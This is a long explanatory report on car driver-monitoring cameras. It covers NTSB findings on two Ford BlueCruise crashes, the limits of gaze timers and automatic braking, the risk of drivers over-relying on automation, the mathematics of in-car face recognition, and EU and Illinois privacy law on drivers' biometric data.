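In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether the camera system could have classified a look at a phone as a look at the road. At a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they put a man in a stationary 2022 Mach-E and adjusted the seat and steering column until the live picture matched the one from the crash. He held a phone where the object had been, then looked at it and at markers on and just below the windscreen. Each time he confirmed that he was looking at the target, they recorded which zone the system assigned to his gaze.

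| Where he looked | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Top of steering wheel | Instruments | | |
| Lower windscreen, left and right | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
| Just below windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below windscreen, left | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |

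In both positions, the system labelled a look at the phone as a look through the windscreen, because the phone was in the driver's line of sight to the road. Its gaze measurement was good enough to distinguish targets just above and below the edge of the windscreen in almost every case.

A test of one man in a parked car can't show how often this happens on the road. He was about 8 cm taller than the driver in the crash, so his position may not match hers exactly. One clear case is still enough to show that a driver could use a phone in this way without a warning, which is all the test had to establish.

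### Two faults in the monitoring

The San Antonio record showed a fault in the timer, which reset to zero after any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look at the screen almost continuously without a warning. This short threshold filters out some single-frame errors, but it also lets the timer reset after real glances too brief for a driver to understand the scene.

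The San Antonio driver's last look at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, and laboratory studies that NTSB cites suggest how short that is. When half of the road scenes contained a hazard, younger people needed about a quarter of a second of video to detect 80% of the hazards, and older people needed nearly half a second. When only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, which is closer to real driving, people given a brief view missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. In a simulator study, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds, who responded in 1.5 seconds and didn't crash.

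The obvious fix is to require a longer look at the road before the timer resets and to add up repeated looks away, as Euro NCAP's rating does, but this might not have saved the Honda's driver. Euro NCAP's total resets after the driver watches the road for two seconds, and nobody knows where the Ford driver looked between his two warnings. Neither warning had kept his attention on the road, so a third might have prompted only another glance.

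The Philadelphia crash exposed the other fault, which is harder to repair. The system treated a gaze towards the road as attention to the road, whatever was in between. The software has to detect the phone itself, but a camera on the steering column is badly placed for that. In this crash it recorded only the phone's bottom edge. A second camera near the mirror would have a better view of the driver's hands. Good ratings don't rule out this problem. IIHS gave BlueCruise's driver monitoring the best mark in its 2024 round, and Euro NCAP's phone tests leave out a phone held in the centre of the driver's view, roughly where this one was.

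### Alcohol, speed and missing brakes

NTSB treats the two driver-monitoring faults as safety problems that the investigations revealed, not as formally determined causes of either crash. The probable cause in San Antonio was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, which NTSB attributes to overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia it was impairment by alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, together with distraction and overreliance.

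| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Ford driver | No signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL; legal standard 0.08 |
| Speed | 120 km/h in a 113 km/h zone | 117 km/h in a 72 km/h zone |
| Stationary car | Driver's blood alcohol 0.326 g/dL, which may be why it had stopped | Breakdown, with a second driver helping |
| Automatic braking | None | None |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested at most 0.2 seconds before impact |

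Speed mattered most in the Philadelphia crash. If the driver had been travelling at the speed limit, she would have had the Elantra in view for almost eight seconds instead of five, although another car swerving out of her lane just ahead may have blocked her view for part of that time. BlueCruise did not require her to use Ford's speed-limit feature, and even that feature can be set to 32 km/h above the limit.

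Neither car braked for the obstacle. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise trigger false braking. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that works at higher speeds, but it requires matching camera and radar detections with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the camera and radar detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of five.

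Better automatic braking would probably have reduced harm more than better monitoring. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 119 km/h that brakes hard 44 metres before an obstacle will hit it at about 63 km/h. According to the injury data it cites, this drop in speed cuts the probability of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash from about 76% to less than 1%. Automatic braking also works when the driver is drunk or has stopped responding to warnings. From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new cars to activate for stationary vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h, including at night.

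### Recommendations and investigations

NTSB (2026) recommended that Ford change the monitoring in its new vehicles so that it warns drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and times warnings to keep glances away as short as possible. It also asked Ford to limit speeding and to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is active, since drivers can switch it off. It asked NHTSA to require monitoring with the same three abilities in all new cars capable of partial automation, and to require those cars to record what the automation was doing and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. It repeated an earlier request for technology that stops drunk drivers. The letters, dated 14 April, asked for replies within 90 days.

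The data requirement matters because investigators can't judge the monitoring without recorded data. Ford recorded the gaze data voluntarily, and the NTSB could read it only with Ford's help and a special tool from the camera system's supplier. In San Antonio, another module, which should have saved images of the road, recorded nothing.

Ford pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk. It said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters on the day of the hearing. At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. If she is right, Ford can't blame the two faults on old software.

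NHTSA told Reuters that it had three investigations into BlueCruise pending and would review the recommendations. The main investigation began as a preliminary inquiry in April 2024, and in January 2025 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024 (*Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2025). Hope (2025), in *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*, describes this stage as essentially one step from a recall. In June 2025, NHTSA told Ford in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) that it knew of four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. These are enough to show a pattern of failing to stop for stationary vehicles, though far too few to estimate a rate.

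Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot. In September 2026, a member of Congress asked NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, according to Lambert's *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026).

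### Does monitoring encourage overreliance?

Some critics argue that a driver camera makes hands-free driving seem safe. Carmakers can present the camera as the reason it is safe to let go of the wheel, and drivers may assume they are paying enough attention if they get no warning. If this effect is strong, cars with both the camera and the hands-free mode could be more dangerous than cars with neither.

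The two crashes fit this argument, and NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance contributed to both. The San Antonio driver later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and his car had also recorded him as attentive. His glances at the screen were too short to trigger a warning, though he may not have been thinking about the timer. The Philadelphia driver had been warned for looking away, and 26 seconds later she was looking towards the windscreen, probably with a phone in front of it. NTSB takes this as a sign that she was avoiding the warnings. That is plausible, but nobody interviewed her about it, and a drunk driver may hold a phone on top of the wheel for no particular reason.

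In an IIHS survey of regular users of three companies' systems, owners of GM's Super Cruise, a hands-free system with a driver camera, were the most likely to be comfortable treating their car as self-driving (52%). Owners of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which required hands on the wheel, were the least likely (12%). The survey can't show that the camera made the difference, because Super Cruise also steers more capably, works only on mapped roads and has different marketing and buyers.

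There is better evidence that the automation itself causes overreliance. The NTSB found overreliance in four earlier crashes, from 2016 to 2019, in Teslas that monitored attention only through the steering wheel. In the first, near Williston, Florida, the system was active for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. Drivers also do more secondary tasks with newer systems that steer for longer without interruption than with older ones from the same carmaker. After a system has worked for months on an empty motorway, its driver comes to believe that watching the road is unnecessary, whether or not the car has a camera.

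Drivers may still crash even when monitoring keeps their eyes on the road. In a 2018 test-track study led by Victor, whose team came largely from Volvo, 76 people supervised a car that steered itself very reliably until it met an obstacle it did not react to. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them, more than a quarter, crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, because many expected the car to deal with it. Even a perfect gaze camera would have rated those drivers attentive.

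On this evidence, removing the camera from a partly automated car would be a mistake, since overreliance was already common without it. The criticism is stronger when a camera is used to justify hands-free driving, because some research suggests that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with the system. The criticism hardly applies to an ordinary distraction warning in a car that the driver steers, because the driver soon feels the consequences of looking away.

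A carmaker could test much of this with a software update. It could give a randomly chosen half of its cars a stricter timer, or require hands on the wheel in that half, then compare how long drivers in each group look away, how often they brake late and, with enough cars, how often they crash. Monitoring should stay on in both groups, since switching it off for an experiment would be hard to defend.

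## Identifying drivers and handling their images

A car can warn a distracted driver without knowing who is driving, and EU law forbids the compulsory distraction warning system from identifying anyone. Vehicles that recognise faces do so for other purposes, such as adjusting seats and recording shifts. Stored images are the larger privacy risk, because people at a manufacturer or an employer can look at them. Deleting images inside the car protects drivers' privacy best, but it can destroy the only evidence of what a driver was doing before a crash.

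### How a car recognises a face

After the software finds the face and its keypoints, as it does for gaze measurement, it straightens the image so that the eyes are always in the same place. A convolutional network then converts the image into an embedding, a list of perhaps 128 numbers. Developers can train the network with groups of three images, as Celona and colleagues did for distraction, so that only images of the same person produce similar lists.

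A new driver enrols by looking at the camera, and the car stores the resulting embedding. On later trips, the software compares the new embedding with each stored one. If it scales every list to a length of 1, a common measure of similarity is:

Similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Suppose each list had only three numbers, with (0.60, 0.80, 0) stored for the driver and (0.48, 0.80, 0.36) computed from today's image. The similarity is 0.288 + 0.64 + 0, or about 0.93. A stranger whose image gave (0.80, 0, 0.60) would score 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the car accepts the driver and rejects the stranger. A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects the real driver more often, for instance in low sun or after a change of glasses.

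SAE International (2019), an engineering association, reports that ordinary automotive cameras with fairly low resolution are good enough to identify drivers. An in-car system also needs far less computing than an airport surveillance system, because it compares faces only with those of the drivers on file.

### False matches with five drivers

If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching any one stored driver, a car with five enrolled drivers would accept about one stranger in 2,000. This chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵, or about 0.05%, if the comparisons are independent. The 1 in 10,000 rate is an assumption, and the real rate depends on the threshold, the camera and the people.

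| False-match rate per comparison | 1 driver enrolled | 5 drivers | 200 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 4.9% | 87% |

The same software could therefore work well in a family car and badly in a depot with 200 drivers. A depot can avoid most of the problem by having drivers enter a staff number first, so the software compares each face with a single record.

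The calculation is least reliable for relatives, who are also the most likely to borrow the car. If one of the five enrolled drivers is the borrower's brother, and the software matches the two 5% of the time, the chance of a false match rises from 0.05% to about 5%. Error rates may also differ between groups of people, as they do for other face software.

The harm from a false match depends on how the match is used. Setting the wrong seat position is a small nuisance. Unlocking the door for the wrong person is more serious, and putting the wrong name in a shift record could get a driver blamed for someone else's phone use.

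### Systems on sale

Face Connect, a system in the Genesis GV60 electric car, uses near-infrared light to recognise the driver, locks or unlocks the doors and loads the driver's settings, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. The driver also needs a fingerprint to start the car without a key, so a false face match would not be enough to drive it away.

In China, Volvo Cars offers face recognition for logging in to the car. According to its privacy notice, the car stores the facial features but does not keep the original image or send it out. The function is off by default, and drivers can instead log in by scanning a code with their phone app.

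Fleets mostly want to know which driver was in which truck. Samsara's *Camera ID Driver Consent* explains that its Camera ID feature assigns drivers to vehicles, trips and safety events. Netradyne's *Biometric Data Processing Regulatory Overview* covers a similar optional feature, the Visual Login System. Biometric Update's *New EU vehicle safety rules create tailwind for biometric driver monitoring* reports that Mettis AI, a start-up in Spain, uses face recognition to link driving records to the right person. It also mentions a proposal by Fraser Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, for biometric checks in tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours.

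### Why a distraction warning needs no identity

A distraction timer needs only the direction of the driver's gaze and the time spent looking away. Four seconds of looking at a phone in the lap count the same for every driver, so the timer doesn't need the driver's identity. The European Commission's technical rules allow a distraction warning to use a camera but forbid it from identifying the driver. They define biometric data as the result of technical processing that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. This definition covers a face embedding but not a gaze angle.

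Eyelid measurements saved from earlier drives would help to detect a driver who sets off tired. A carmaker could link these measurements to a key, or to a profile the driver picks on the screen, instead of identifying the driver by face. People who share a key would then get the wrong values, so the system should check the saved values against the first few minutes of driving.

### Where the images go

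| Route | Who can see the images | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Processed and deleted in the car | Nobody, if the system works as described | Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does |
| Saved as a clip around an event | The vehicle's owner, investigators, sometimes police | The clip lacks context, or someone else controls it |
| Sent to the manufacturer | Engineers and people who label images | Staff copy or share them |
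| Shown to an employer | Managers and the camera supplier's reviewers | Constant surveillance, discipline for faulty alerts |

A warning system can delete each image as soon as it has measured the gaze and eyelids, without affecting its warnings. A grey camera that records 1,280 by 800 pixels 30 times a second produces about 110 gigabytes an hour before compression. Storing only five measurements per frame, at four bytes each, would take about 2 megabytes an hour.

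It is harder to prove that a car deletes its images. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* reports privacy advocates' complaint that regulators have set up no independent audit, and says Volvo has acknowledged processing driver-monitoring data on external servers. The Volvo claim is weak evidence because it reached Carscoops from the Belgian broadcaster VRT through the newsletter Risky Business. Its significance also depends largely on whether the car sends images or only measurements. In Germany, however, ntv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) found even data-protection advocates satisfied with the new requirement.

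Event cameras keep more video. They record continuously into a small memory, overwriting the oldest footage. When a trigger such as hard braking occurs, the camera saves, for example, the ten seconds before and the five seconds after. Four such events in a nine-hour shift would leave one minute of saved video. The trigger can't distinguish bad driving from good, since braking hard for a child in the road looks much like braking hard after reading a message.

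Bloomberg Government's *Cars' Biometric Features Must Evolve to Ease Privacy Concerns* warns that carmakers may in limited circumstances have to give biometric data to police without telling the driver. Deleting drivers' images before such a request would prevent a company from having to hand them over.

### Tesla's customer images

In April 2023, Reuters reported that groups of Tesla employees had privately shared images from customers' cars between 2019 and 2022. Nine former employees described the practice, according to Fortune (2023). One recalled seeing inside people's garages, and one video apparently showed a naked man approaching a car. Popular Science's *Tesla employees allegedly viewed and joked about drivers' car camera footage* reports that staff also turned some images into memes.

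Staff could see the images because people have to label training data. According to F&I and Showroom, a car-trade magazine, Tesla had employed hundreds of people since 2016, first in Africa and later in the United States, to mark pedestrians, street signs, garage doors and other objects. Tesla's privacy notice described camera recordings as anonymous and not linked to the customer or vehicle. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that several employees told Reuters a company program could show where a recording was made. A recording of a garage would then hardly be anonymous, because its location could identify the owner.

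The evidence comes from interviews. Silicon UK's *Tesla Staff Shared Sensitive Customer Images* reports that Reuters contacted more than 300 former employees and that more than a dozen answered, all anonymously. Reuters did not obtain any of the images, and some former employees said they had seen images shared only for work, such as when asking a colleague for help with a label. Nine people describing the same practice is still fairly strong evidence that it happened, though it can't show how many employees took part.

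The best-known examples came from outward-facing cameras, so the case was not mainly about driver monitoring. It is relevant because cabin camera images would need the same kind of labelling, and they show the customer's face. A promise of anonymity is also weaker when the image itself identifies the person.

*A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations* (Mollman, 2023) describes a proposed class action filed the day after the report. US senators Markey and Blumenthal wrote to Tesla asking why its safeguards had failed and whether executives had known.

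Carmakers can collect many of the recordings they need without using customers' cars. A privacy notice from Volvo Cars describes dedicated test vehicles whose recordings help the company develop several systems, including driver monitoring. Test vehicles still film other road users, and hired drivers are less varied than customers, but they know that someone will watch the video.

### What EU law covers

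*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) sets the main limits. Drowsiness and distraction warning systems may not continuously record or keep data beyond what they need within a "closed-loop system". They must delete the data immediately after processing, and nobody may ever make it available to third parties.

These rules leave large gaps. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "closed-loop system", so it is unclear whether a loop that passes through the manufacturer's own server would qualify. "Immediately after processing" is also vague. Adding up short glances takes 30 seconds, measuring PERCLOS takes a minute or so, and a calibration may be useful for the whole drive. It seems reasonable to keep measurements for these periods, but not images.

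The most important gap is that the deletion rule applies only to the two warnings. As the regulation is worded, the rule does not cover images that the same camera may collect for other functions, such as unlocking the car, making video calls or monitoring the driver during partial automation.

In Recital 10, part of the regulation's introduction, the European Union goes further than the technical rules and calls for these safety systems to work without any biometric information, including facial recognition. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. The European Commission's narrower ban on identification is also more workable, since a ban on measuring any bodily feature could rule out measuring eyelids.

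The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers what the vehicle rules leave out. An image of a recognisable driver is personal data even if no software identifies the person. Whoever controls the data needs a legal basis, must tell the driver the purpose and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data for identification, with limited exceptions (AI Act, *Recital 39*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Explicit consent is one exception, so a carmaker can offer face unlocking to someone who chooses it.

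### Emotion recognition and fatigue at work

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that classifies truck drivers as angry or sad could therefore be illegal. The ban doesn't cover fatigue detection, because Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the meaning of "emotion". It gives the example of systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents. The recital doesn't mention distraction, but where someone is looking isn't an emotion either.

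The boundary will matter more as suppliers combine functions. Biometric Update's article on the EU rules mentions research teams in Australia and the UK that are developing face-based systems to detect fatigue, emotional state and blood alcohol together. A European haulier could probably use the fatigue output but would need a safety reason to use the emotional one. It is less clear whether preventing road rage would suffice. A manager who used the emotional output to judge a driver's attitude could not claim a safety reason.

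A system exempt from the AI Act's emotion ban may still be high-risk under the Act if it monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. High-risk uses carry duties such as human oversight. A monthly score that decides a driver's bonus would probably count as evaluation, but a fatigue alarm that sounds only in the cab is unlikely to.

### Lawsuits over cameras in Illinois

The most active American litigation over biometric data is under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers scans of face geometry and allows individuals to sue. The law requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and to get a signed release.

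Truck drivers sued Lytx, a supplier of cab cameras, under this law. They alleged that the cameras scanned the geometry of their faces to predict distraction, without proper notice or consent. Lytx denied wrongdoing and, according to CDLLife's *Judge approves $4.25 million payout in Lytx trucker face scan lawsuit*, maintains that the law doesn't apply to its technology. The central dispute is whether software collects biometric data if it measures a face without identifying the person. In an early ruling for the drivers, the judge decided that they did not have to allege that the data was used for identification, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

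That ruling only let the case continue, and the parties settled without a trial. A federal judge approved the $4.25 million settlement on 25 July 2025, according to Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025). The drivers' lawyers had estimated the class at about 85,000 people, as FreightWaves' *Drivers settle class action with Lytx over in-cab surveillance, data gathering* reports, but only 3,599, about 4%, shared in the payout. Each was due roughly $650 to $850, according to FreightWaves' *Each driver's payout in Lytx Illinois biometrics case*. The settlement set no precedent, so the dispute over what counts as biometric data remains open.

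Samsara's case was different because Camera ID does identify drivers. The company agreed to pay $3.95 million, and the court scheduled a final approval hearing for 16 October 2025, according to ClassAction.org's *$3.95M Samsara Dash Cam Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*. The haulier J.B. Hunt agreed to pay more than $976,000 over its use of Lytx cameras, with a hearing set for 7 January 2026, according to the same site's *$976K+ J.B. Hunt Settlement Ends Class Action Lawsuit*.

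Other cases have moved more slowly. In May 2025, a judge refused to dismiss a claim against HMD Trucking and rejected its argument that federal trucking law overrides the Illinois act (Bloomberg Law, *HMD Trucking Worker Advances Lawsuit Over Face-Scan Collection*, 2025). Two Ryder drivers settled their claims that September, but other drivers can still sue (Bloomberg Government, *Ryder Drivers Agree to Settle Truck Camera Biometric Data Suit*, 2025). A 2024 suit against Omnitracs, another camera supplier, also raises the question of whether Solera acquired drivers' data when it bought the company in 2021 (Biometric Update).

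A case against Hyundai could matter more for ordinary motorists, because it concerns the driver-monitoring system in a private car. The owner argues that Hyundai collected biometric data without telling buyers or getting their consent. At a hearing on 11 February 2026, appeal judges put tough questions to her lawyer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026). If the data never leave the customer's car, it is debatable whether the manufacturer has collected anything, an issue that is less prominent with fleet cameras.

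Potential damages have fallen. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the same appeal court applied a 2024 amendment to cases that were already pending. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* explains that damages now count once per person instead of once per scan, with limits of $1,000 for negligence and $5,000 for intentional violations. For a haulier that negligently scanned each of 500 drivers 250 times, maximum liability would drop from $125 million to $500,000, which is still far more than written consent forms would cost.

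### The case for and against cameras at work

Klepper (2026) observes in *It's about safety, not a peep show* that driver-facing cameras are now standard in many fleets' safety programmes. The best argument for them is that coaching based on video reduces risky driving, although nobody has yet shown that it reduces crashes. Employers also have a stronger reason to monitor truck drivers than office workers, because a tired truck driver can kill people who never agreed to the risk.

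Video can also protect the driver. If the other motorist in a collision claims that the trucker was on the phone, a clip showing both hands on the wheel and eyes on the road would refute it. But if the employer can use the clip to dismiss a driver and the driver can't get a copy to contest a claim, the video mostly protects the employer.

Drivers' objections are also serious. A long-haul driver may eat, phone home and sleep in the cab, so a camera there intrudes more than one above a factory machine. The driver doesn't know which moments the system will save, even if it saves only a minute of video a day.

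False alerts are more harmful when they go to a manager. Suppose someone drives 45 hours a week for work, never touches a phone, and gets one false phone alert every 20 hours, the rate that Euro NCAP suggests for cars. The driver would get nine false alerts in four weeks, on average. If the company disciplines anyone with three alerts in that period, and the alerts occur independently, this driver has a 99% chance of being disciplined. With one false alert every 200 hours, the chance is still 6%, or about 12 innocent drivers in a fleet of 200. Drivers whose eyes or glasses cause camera errors would be over-represented among them.

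A company should therefore have a person watch the clip before disciplining a driver, and let the driver see it and respond. Review costs money and means that more people see the images. Reviewing only alerts that might have consequences for the driver would limit both.

Consent gives drivers little protection when they can lose their jobs for refusing. In 2021, Amazon required its delivery drivers to sign a form accepting face recognition and biometric data collection, and some quit over it, according to IAPP's *Amazon requires drivers to sign 'biometric consent' form* (2021). Samsara acknowledges in its guidance that consent is more complicated in employment, because European law requires it to be freely given, but leaves employers to obtain it.

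Quebec has a better rule. According to Samsara's summary, an organisation there must offer an alternative to anyone who refuses biometric identification, and must notify the regulator before building a biometric database. A personal code or card can identify drivers for shift records, just as Camera ID does. Drivers can lend each other cards, so an employer that suspects this has some reason to prefer facial recognition, but most fleets could offer the choice.

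Samsara deletes Camera ID data 90 days after the employer deactivates the driver or turns the feature off, so the face data of a driver who stays ten years could be kept for ten years and three months. If the employer forgets to deactivate a driver who leaves, the 90-day period does not start.

### What each protection costs

| Protection | Cost in crash investigation | Cost in testing for bias |
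|---|---|---|
| Processing in the car | Evidence may be lost with the car's memory | Developers must recruit volunteers instead of sampling customers |
| Measurements in place of images | Nobody can check the software's reading | Errors for one group look like real behaviour |
| Short retention | Evidence may disappear before anyone asks for it | Rare failures are harder to collect |
| Hardware shutter | No record while it is closed | People who close it drop out of the data |

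The Philadelphia crash shows the weakness of storing measurements instead of images as a compromise. Only the single saved image revealed that the driver was probably holding a phone. From the measurements alone, the driver would have appeared attentive, and investigators would have had no explanation for the failure to brake.

The same problem affects tests for bias. If the software mistakes narrow eyes for closed ones, it logs "eyes closed", just as it would for a driver who had fallen asleep. A carmaker could learn from anonymous counts that some cars give ten times as many warnings as others, but someone would have to look at images of the drivers' faces to find out why.

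Short retention loses little useful data if the car makes an exception for crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, so a fixed seven-day limit would have erased the gaze record before anyone at the company knew to ask for it. A better design would overwrite everything within a minute or so unless the airbags fire or the car detects an impact. In either case, it would lock a few seconds of measurements and perhaps one image per second inside the car, encrypted, for release only with the owner's permission or a court order. If an employer owns the truck, the driver's permission would be needed too.

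The EU's rules make it difficult to keep a driver's gaze data or images for crash research. The compulsory crash recorder stores speed, braking and the state of the safety systems, but its data must be anonymous, and national authorities may use them only for accident research and analysis. The recorder isn't required to store the driver's gaze or any images. Saving these from the distraction warning system would probably conflict with the duty to delete them immediately, so lawmakers would have to add a narrow exception for serious crashes. The exception would be worthwhile, because without it Europe will find it hard to learn whether the cameras it requires detect what drivers were doing before they crashed.

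A hardware shutter gives the driver the most certainty because it blocks the camera's view regardless of what the software does, but closing it while the car is moving disables the warning. EU rules require the car to show a constant failure message if the camera receives no light while the system is active. A shutter makes more sense in a parked vehicle, especially a truck with a bed in the cab, where closing it does not reduce safety.

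Recruited volunteers are a better source of images for bias testing than customers. Developers need to know each person's skin tone, eyelid opening and eyewear, and they can't get these details from a customer's car without collecting additional sensitive data. Volunteers can knowingly provide this information and withdraw it later without risking their job or the use of their car. Recruiting them is expensive, since a test with 59 people in each of a dozen groups could need up to about 700 volunteers, but the carmaker can reuse the recordings each time it changes the software.
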